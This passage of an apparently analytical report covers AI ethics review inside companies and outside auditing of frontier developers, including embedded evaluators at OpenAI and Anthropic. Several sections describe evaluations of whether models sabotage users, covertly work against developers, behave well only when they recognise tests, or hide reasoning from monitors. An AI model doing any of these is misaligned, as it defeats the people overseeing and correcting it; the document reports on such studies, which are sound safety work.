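Screening then separates routine cases from difficult ones. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* includes Microsoft's account of its categories. "Restricted uses" face specific limits on development or deployment. "Unsupported uses" are foreseeable ones that the company didn't design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. "Sensitive uses" must go to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI for further scrutiny. A case counts as sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could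 do one of three things:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights.

Microsoft's example for the human rights criterion is camera systems in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble, so the police agent would clearly qualify. The criteria include foreseeable misuse, as safety scenarios do, so a team can't avoid review by describing only the use it hopes for.

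Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. It handled over 450 of them in the year to June 2026, nearly twice the annual average for the earlier years. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists health care and the sciences as the notable growth areas. A year later, more than 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Reviewers of custom systems know who the buyer is, so they can refuse on grounds that would make no sense for a product on general sale.

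Hard cases go to more senior people. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds oversight meetings quarterly, so it probably can't decide most cases itself. 9to5Google reports that in Google's early system, a group of senior experts advised on cases and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult ones, including those that affected several products.

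Google's reviewers can approve a launch, approve it with recommendations or ask for a more thorough rework. They consider how severe and likely a harm is, but also the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool would help patients who have no specialist nearby. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, reviewers often require a team to test its product with people from varied backgrounds.

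The conditions set by an ethics review can change, as they did for Imagen, an early Google image generator. Google's reviewers worried about deepfakes and at first blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. After testers complained, researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could recognise and block the photorealistic ones, so they allowed other pictures of people. This addressed the concern about deepfakes, but concerns about stereotypes remained, and Google decided against a public release at that time. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes how the company that year weighed deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and artists, and chose to make generated photorealistic images of people available with filters and testing.

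Outright refusals are harder to trace. Google put a general-purpose facial recognition service on hold in 2018. Microsoft claims it has declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. For example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had turned down a Californian police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras.

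The published case numbers are mostly counts of submissions, so they don't show how many cases reviewers changed or refused. Google completed more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and does not appear to have published a newer total. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert launch reviews guided by the AI Principles, and a forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

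### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's refusal

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

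On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In the accompanying post, *Responsible AI*, Google said it regularly reviews its policies and updates them when necessary. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, also argued in the post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google's principles still refer to international law and human rights. The central test, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), is whether the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

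A Google reviewer who received the drone-targeting agent in 2024 could have rejected it by citing a published ban. A reviewer today has to argue that the risks are too great, against colleagues who can point to a large contract and a government that wants the product. Case-by-case review can allow systems that most people would accept but a flat ban might exclude, such as one that shoots down incoming missiles. But outsiders can check whether a company follows a flat ban much more easily than they can check its private judgement about benefits.

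The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designating the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The chief executive makes the decision in a dispute of that size, regardless of the formal review procedure.

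### Three studies of ethics work

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed people who lead ethics work inside Silicon Valley companies. They found that the commitment to ethics was in tension with three older beliefs and risked being absorbed by them. Meritocracy encourages engineers to think that clever people like themselves are best placed to solve ethical problems. Technological solutionism is the belief that more technology will solve the problem, and market fundamentalism makes ethics acceptable only as far as the market rewards it. All three make it awkward to recommend not building something. The interviews show how ethics leaders understood their own position, but they don't record what happened to their recommendations.

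Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at daily work. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics workers, who nevertheless lacked the authority to require changes, and three features of the companies kept getting in their way:

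- Power lay with the managers responsible for launching products. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model and shortly before the launch date, when a serious objection was most expensive.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users. One intern's job was to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restricting it, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong.
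- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Ethics workers adapted by persuading people one at a time. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". That can work, but it gives her little basis for objecting to a product that serves its buyer better at everyone else's expense. Results also depended on who was on the team. A director whose work relied heavily on automation told the researchers he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

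Speaking up could be risky, and interviewees thought it was riskier for people from marginalised groups. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The company later changed how it reviews research and brought dozens of responsible AI teams into one organisation, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

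Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The 25 who agreed may not be typical, and the study can't show how often companies ignore their reviewers. They cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

At Stanford, researchers who win certain grants can't receive the money until they complete the university's Ethics and Society Review. They write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines responds, and sometimes asks for another round. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and society review*, studied the review's first year, when it covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme.

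Researchers who had been through the ethics review were surveyed and interviewed about it. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. Only about 26 people responded, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The responses were also the researchers' own impressions, and there was no comparison group. Even so, the result is encouraging, because the review was mandatory and took place before the work started. A company could do the same by withholding a project's computing budget until its review is finished. However, a product team would probably be less patient than a university researcher, and a panel that wants to help projects improve may rarely reject one.

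### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise on the ethics of its AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met.

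The argument was mostly about who should sit on the council, but the council also had little power. Its eight members could only advise, and Google planned four meetings that year, far too few for them to examine all its AI projects.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned. By then, public embarrassment had led Axon to pause the project, though the board's vote had not stopped it.

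The facial recognition decision didn't last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Axon's ethics board had done its job, with relevant experts voting clearly on a specific proposal, but no rule obliged the company to follow the board's advice or at least explain publicly why it hadn't.

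### Automated reviews at Meta

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which cover privacy and harm to society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complicated issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

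Meta's argument is reasonable, because a reviewer who has to approve a new button colour has less time to review an agent that talks to teenagers. But the questionnaire is a weak point, because the people who fill it in want to launch. If a company processed 9,000 reviews a year automatically and 1% of them were serious cases described as routine, 90 serious cases would go ahead without human review. Having people check a random sample of the automatic approvals would show roughly how often this happens.

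Microsoft also relies on employees' answers when it assigns requirements automatically. It has added quality checks to that process and, over the past year, updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI. Both changes should help when an employee's answers are wrong, if someone with authority reads the complaint.

### One team or two

Safety staff complain that ethics review is vague. One participant in the Ali study recalled that when he recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Such questions often had no clear answer. Two reviewers may reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and an objection raised a week before launch looks arbitrary. Reviewers also have to cover everything from stereotypes in pictures to weapons, which leaves little time for rare disasters. A worthy purpose can also make a dangerous system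 look acceptable, but an agent that does research for a children's hospital can still break into another company's network. A review that starts with the customer could also miss harm from the company's own tests, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Ethics staff complain that safety work is too narrow. The police agent would reach none of the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, which cover weapons, hacking and AI research. Nor would 50 wrongful police files a day meet California's definition of a catastrophe. In March 2023 Gebru and three co-authors criticised an open letter on AI risk for dwelling on hypothetical future dangers while companies were already exploiting workers and reinforcing discrimination. Safety staff also tend to treat questions of rights as questions of error rates. Once the agent misidentifies white and black residents equally often, a team may report that it has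 dealt with fairness, even if the police send the cameras only to black neighbourhoods.

Each side's complaint about what the other overlooks seems right, which is a reason to have both kinds of reviewer. This doesn't settle whether they should be on the same team.

The large companies have been moving ethics review and work on dangerous uses closer together. By 2023 Google had combined its ethics reviews, technical safety testing, and privacy and security reviews in a single pre-launch process. Microsoft has rebuilt its internal Responsible AI Standard so that it leads teams to the same requirements as the company's separate framework for frontier models. This saves work because a product team describes its agent only once, and the ethics reviewers get the error rates they need without repeated requests. A single process also makes it harder to launch with one approval while the other is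 still pending.

A merged team may neglect work that doesn't produce a number. If it has ten working days and must report both a hacking score and an opinion on whether a police force can be trusted, the hacking test will probably get most of the time, because someone will notice if its result is missing. The Ali study found this pressure even within ethics teams, where people spent their time trying to invent measurements of fairness when they could have been changing products.

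A sensible compromise is to share the form, the evidence and the launch gate, but require two signatures from people with separate managers. Good results in one review then couldn't make up for a problem in the other, such as a bad customer or a network that leaks. If the two reviewers disagree with the product team, the case should go to someone who isn't responsible for sales, as with other risk decisions. A second signature takes extra time, and a company with 40 employees may have to hire an outside reviewer for the few customers that raise hard questions.

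### Who pays for ethics review

The review itself is cheap. If each of Microsoft's 450 sensitive cases took 60 hours, a hypothetical but fairly generous figure, the work would require about 15 full-time reviewers, who would cost $4.5 million a year at $300,000 each. Refusing the police contract would cost more than four times as much in lost revenue, which no ethics budget includes.

Money usually runs short when a company has to act on a review's findings. Ali and colleagues found that when a company sets nothing aside for ethics work, its ethics staff sometimes try to persuade product teams to pay for it. The work might involve collecting a new dataset, relabelling an old one or testing how a system treats different groups. The person who decides whether to pay is then the one whose launch the work would delay. A central fund would remove that conflict. So would a rule that every project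 reserves, say, 2% of its budget for changes that reviewers require and loses the money if it isn't used.

Central teams are vulnerable in a different way, because they bring in no revenue when a company is looking for savings. In 2020, Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that a reorganisation cut the team to about seven in October 2022, and that Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and runs the sensitive-uses reviews, and said it was still increasing its investment in the field.

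Google's review team moved into the company's compliance office in 2022. *Wired* reported in early 2024 that Google had split the team up and moved most of it to the trust and safety division. *Business Insider* reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs among its risk reviewers. Meta linked the cuts to its progress in automating the reviewers' work.

Reorganisation doesn't always weaken a review, and the number of cases at Google rose after its team moved to compliance. But a company that cuts reviewers while its caseload grows has less time for each case. Case counts from Microsoft and Google would be far more useful if the companies also published how many reviewers they had and how many projects those reviewers stopped.

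## Checking the work from inside and outside

Companies supply nearly all the public figures about how they anticipate dangerous uses, such as the number of ethics cases they handle and the share of compute that goes to safety. Investors, by comparison, expect an auditor to check a company's accounts. Outside organisations have tested frontier developers' models for years. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, mostly on terms set by the developers.

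### What an auditor needs to establish

Suppose the company behind the coding agent has a rule that its hacking tests must run on a network with no connection to the internet. An auditor can check four things about the rule:

- Whether it exists. The auditor reads it and finds out who approved it and when.
- Whether staff follow it. The auditor picks some past tests and compares the network records with the rule.
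- Whether it works. A skilled tester tries to get out of the network.
- Whether the company paid for it. If the board approved four engineers to maintain these networks, the auditor checks how many actually spent their time on that.

A company can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Staff might ignore a well-written rule, or follow it on a network with an unnoticed security flaw. The first check is by far the cheapest, so a company that wants a favourable audit will prefer one that stops there.

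The second check depends on the size of the sample and who picks it. If staff broke the rule in one test out of ten, a random sample of 20 tests has about an 88% chance of including at least one violation, while a random sample of five has only a 41% chance. If the head of testing chooses the 20, the result is weak evidence about the tests left out.

Checking the quality of the scenario work is harder, because its failures are the scenarios that nobody wrote down. One way is to count how many of the past year's incidents, at this company and at others, had an entry in the register before they happened. A company that missed two out of ten did better than one that missed seven, even if both followed their procedures perfectly.

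### Internal audit

Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders. They can read old emails, attend tests unannounced and ask engineers what happened. But the company employs them, and it can cut their budget or decide not to act on what they find. They also rarely publish anything, so outsiders have to ask whether the company has internal auditors, whom they report to and what has changed because of their work.

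At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions. Its independence became a public issue in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. Outsiders can't easily tell whether directors are doing that. The committee depends heavily on what management tells it, which is one reason to have someone else examine the models.

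### Testing the model from outside

The most familiar outside check is for a company to give a testing organisation access to a model shortly before release. The non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the test.

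METR's later assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had somewhat better terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the assessment was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The assessment covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly left out whether it behaves as intended.

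Testing can also end too soon. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a problem with the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have been right, but an outside test is worth much less if the company changes the product afterwards and nobody repeats the test.

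Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that knows them can train its model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Google DeepMind can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Staff at the company suggested this would matter most for cybersecurity and government-run tests.

None of this testing shows whether the company follows its own procedures. METR could measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol writes software without learning whether OpenAI's staff had disconnected the network during a hacking test.

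### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Reviewing a company's risk report means checking its argument. METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot report in 2025 and, in March 2026, the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it. METR read a version with fewer redactions than the public one.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of such behaviour leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with some of the reasoning. The model may have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and METR had found minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR recommended investigating more deeply how often the model recognises a test and whether it can hide its reasoning.

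METR also agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it when the company is deciding whether to release a model. An outside review that arrives a month after launch can't do much about the current model, though it can improve the next report.

Reviewers mostly work from what the company chose to write down, so it is much easier for them to spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence than to notice evidence the company left out. METR could point to the missed misbehaviour only because it had other experience of the model.

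### What embedded evaluators add

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments because they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees. This is the only kind of outside check that could cover all four of the auditor's questions. Embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear power, where resident inspectors from the US regulator work at the plants.

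Auditors' access varies so much that the word "audit" means little without a description of that access. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make audits comparable. They range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks using methods that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors.

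### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for any redactions |
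| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors that should catch it | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests after training are good enough | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

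Apollo has the largest team whose size is public. Six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during OpenAI's internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal this. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) explains that OpenAI will provide training data, intermediate versions of models and records from its monitoring systems, but only for models, periods and questions that the two have agreed on.

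OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything simply because it is unfavourable. The rule on conversations with employees is tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the monitor's records don't show the gap and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

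METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities for the first assessment and decide how to search for misbehaviour, but only in one training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent experiments would ideally include access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The terms of METR's second assessment, which covers the monitors, are preliminary.

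Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the contracts. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, selected internal tests, many records of past runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the equipment. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

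Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an unreleased model can do harm during testing or internal use, when the public has no other way to learn about it. Transluce's complete findings will at least go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives can't settle.

Goodfire's agreement looks least like an audit. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the company isn't in a good position to judge systems it helps to fix.

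### Objections to the OpenAI agreements

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

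Some of the distrust comes from an earlier dispute. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an employee who has watched the dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor anything awkward, even with an approved list.

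OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. These are fair points about a first attempt. The company also has real secrets to protect and had no legal duty to invite anyone.

But the critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The agreements seem well suited to technical questions, such as whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, but much less suited to finding out whether staff follow the company's rules. For that, an auditor needs old messages, unplanned conversations and the freedom to choose what to examine next. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that the company dictated different terms to each assessor. Different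 terms are reasonable for different questions, but they make the four results hard to compare.

### Anthropic's appointment of Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, six days after its chief executive promised to bring in such evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. The team will have access comparable to an employee's, and will test the safeguards on Anthropic's models, assess the models' alignment and try to make them misbehave. The deal isn't exclusive, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

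Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude. A damaging report on Claude's safety would hurt those sales, and everyone on the evaluation team will know that without being told.

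The planned spending is also less definite than it sounds. Each company "expects" to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. Anthropic describes this as building capacity in embedded evaluation. Accenture's press release describes it as an investment "in AI safety" in one place and "in building AI safely" in another. Evaluation is a small part of AI safety, and almost any engineering could count as building AI safely. An auditor checking in 2031 whether the companies had spent the money would first need to establish which of these purposes they had meant.

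On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to use several evaluators with different expertise. They also want evaluators to disclose their methods and the access they had, and to keep full editorial control. AI companies, they say, should not own or govern evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with them.

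Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to fail the last of these conditions. Anthropic acknowledges there are no settled standards for access, reporting or funding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but thinks that in the long run the money should come from a shared pool or from governments. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. Neither arrangement would address Accenture's other business with Anthropic, which could matter more than who pays the fee.

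### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000. Slightly more than half was for consulting and other non-audit work. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. The signatories of the evaluators' letter are asking for something similar.

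The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it was over, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

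The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much. They worked because smoke has a true concentration that a second person can measure. An AI auditor's checks of compute records or network connections can also be repeated, but no measurement can confirm the judgement that a risk is "very low". Payment is a bigger worry for such judgements, because an auditor can favour the client without saying anything provably false.

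An evaluator that refuses payment avoids one source of pressure, but it still needs the company's permission for access and may not get it again after publishing a harsh report. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the researcher Asma Shora argues for independent audits with continuous access that companies cannot withdraw. This would address the problem directly but would probably require a law.

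Non-profit evaluators face different doubts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) more broadly criticises the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the letter, because the same people recur on their boards. For example, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR had earlier advised Transluce. The paper also says that many of the organisations grew on money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with risks to humanity's survival.

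Bak-Coleman shows that the field is small and that its members know each other. This is not evidence that anyone changed a finding, but it matters when a company chooses several evaluators to get different views. Agreement between METR and Transluce may be weaker evidence than agreement between two evaluators with no ties to each other. Accenture may have other problems, but it comes from outside this group.

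### Audit laws and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic signed these agreements voluntarily, and either could let them lapse. Illinois SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. A company can't skip the audit after a bad year, but annual audits are infrequent for companies that release a new model every few months.

California's legislators have considered two other ideas. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but certifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because developers could pick whichever approved organisation seemed easiest to satisfy. AB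 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, gives the public a way to report misconduct and restricts auditors from taking jobs with companies they have recently audited.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody can enforce it in court. It did have some effect, because OpenAI said that its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it significant that OpenAI cited the accord rather than Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

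In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy evaluation programme that developers of the most advanced AI would have to join before releasing their systems. The government would choose the evaluator, so developers couldn't choose their own. Another bill, the VET AI Act, would instead have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators.

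The arrangements differ mainly in who picks the auditor and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce covers its staff; OpenAI covers computing |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly |
| White House accord | The company | The accord leaves this to the company |
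| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from organisations the state has approved | Normally the developer |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The federal government | The government runs the programme |

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A levy on developers, which a public body would use to pay auditors it chose, would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. New York already charges large developers to fund the office that will enforce the RAISE Act, so collecting money this way isn't new.

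### An audit of a 6 percent safety share

Checking whether a company used as much compute on safety as it reported is a statistical problem. Suppose a company reports that safety took 6% of its research compute, the figure Anthropic gave for one week in July. An auditor randomly samples 400 jobs labelled as safety and 400 of the rest, and experts examine what each job was for. In this invented audit, they find that 80 of the 400 safety jobs (20%) were actually capability work, and that 8 of the other 400 (2%) were safety work.

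If every job used the same amount of compute, the corrected share has two parts:

- Safety jobs with the right label: 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8% of all research compute.
- Safety jobs among the rest: 0.94 × 0.02 = about 1.9%.

They add up to about 6.7%. A fifth of the jobs the company labelled as safety were not safety jobs, but the share it reported was still too low, because a 2% error in a group that takes 94% of the compute is larger than a 20% error in a group that takes 6%.

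The large group also causes most of the uncertainty. With only eight jobs out of 400, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.4% by the usual approximation. That alone puts the corrected share between roughly 5.4% and 8%. Sampling error in the safety group moves the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. The audit therefore shows that the labels are unreliable, but it can't show that the company's 6% was wrong.

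Changing how one job in the large group is classified moves the estimate by nearly a quarter of a percentage point, 16 times as much as changing a job labelled as safety. If the company persuaded the auditor to reclassify four jobs in the large group as safety work, its estimated safety share would rise by almost one point. The auditor should therefore write down the rule for dual-purpose work before seeing any jobs, and have two people classify each job separately.

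The auditor would do better to draw about 120 of the same 800 jobs from the safety group and 680 from the rest. That would lower the overall margin of error from about 1.3 points to 1.1. Reducing it to half a point would take several thousand jobs.

The simple version is unsafe to use because real jobs differ enormously in size. One large training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments, so the auditor should examine all the largest jobs and sample the others in proportion to the compute they used. The auditor must also check that the list of jobs is complete. If the company's data centres delivered 100 million processor-hours but the job records add up to only 80 million, the missing fifth could change the safety share far more than any mislabelling.

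If two people each spent half an hour on each of the 800 jobs, the work would take 800 hours, or 100 working days. At $2,000 a day, that would cost $200,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

### Documents to request, and signs of a hollow audit

Someone judging a company's anticipation work, as an auditor, a regulator or a large customer, can start by asking for these documents:

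- The scenario register with its full history of changes, not just the latest version.
- Test plans and thresholds, with proof that the company fixed them before it saw the results.
- The records of a sample of tests that the auditor picked.
- Every exception to a safety rule in the past year, with the name of the person who approved it.
- Records of each time someone stopped or delayed work, and who allowed it to restart.
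- Approved budgets for safety staff and compute, next to what the company actually spent.
- The rule for labelling jobs as safety work, and the job records behind any published share.
- The auditor's contract, including any other business between the two companies.
- A list of what earlier auditors asked for and didn't get.
- Earlier findings that the company has not yet fixed, with the date of each.

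An outsider will often be refused some of these. A regulator can insist on them and a customer can buy elsewhere, but everyone else has to judge the audit from its published report, where a few warning signs are fairly easy to spot.

One bad sign in an audit is a conclusion broader than the auditor's access supports, such as a statement that a model is "safe" after tests of its hacking ability alone. Another is a report that doesn't mention the terms of the auditor's access. Transluce and Apollo have both secured the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, so an auditor who doesn't mention any restrictions either had none, which would be unusual, or agreed not to talk about them. A third bad sign is that the auditor read policies and interviewed managers but never looked at a record that the company hadn't selected.

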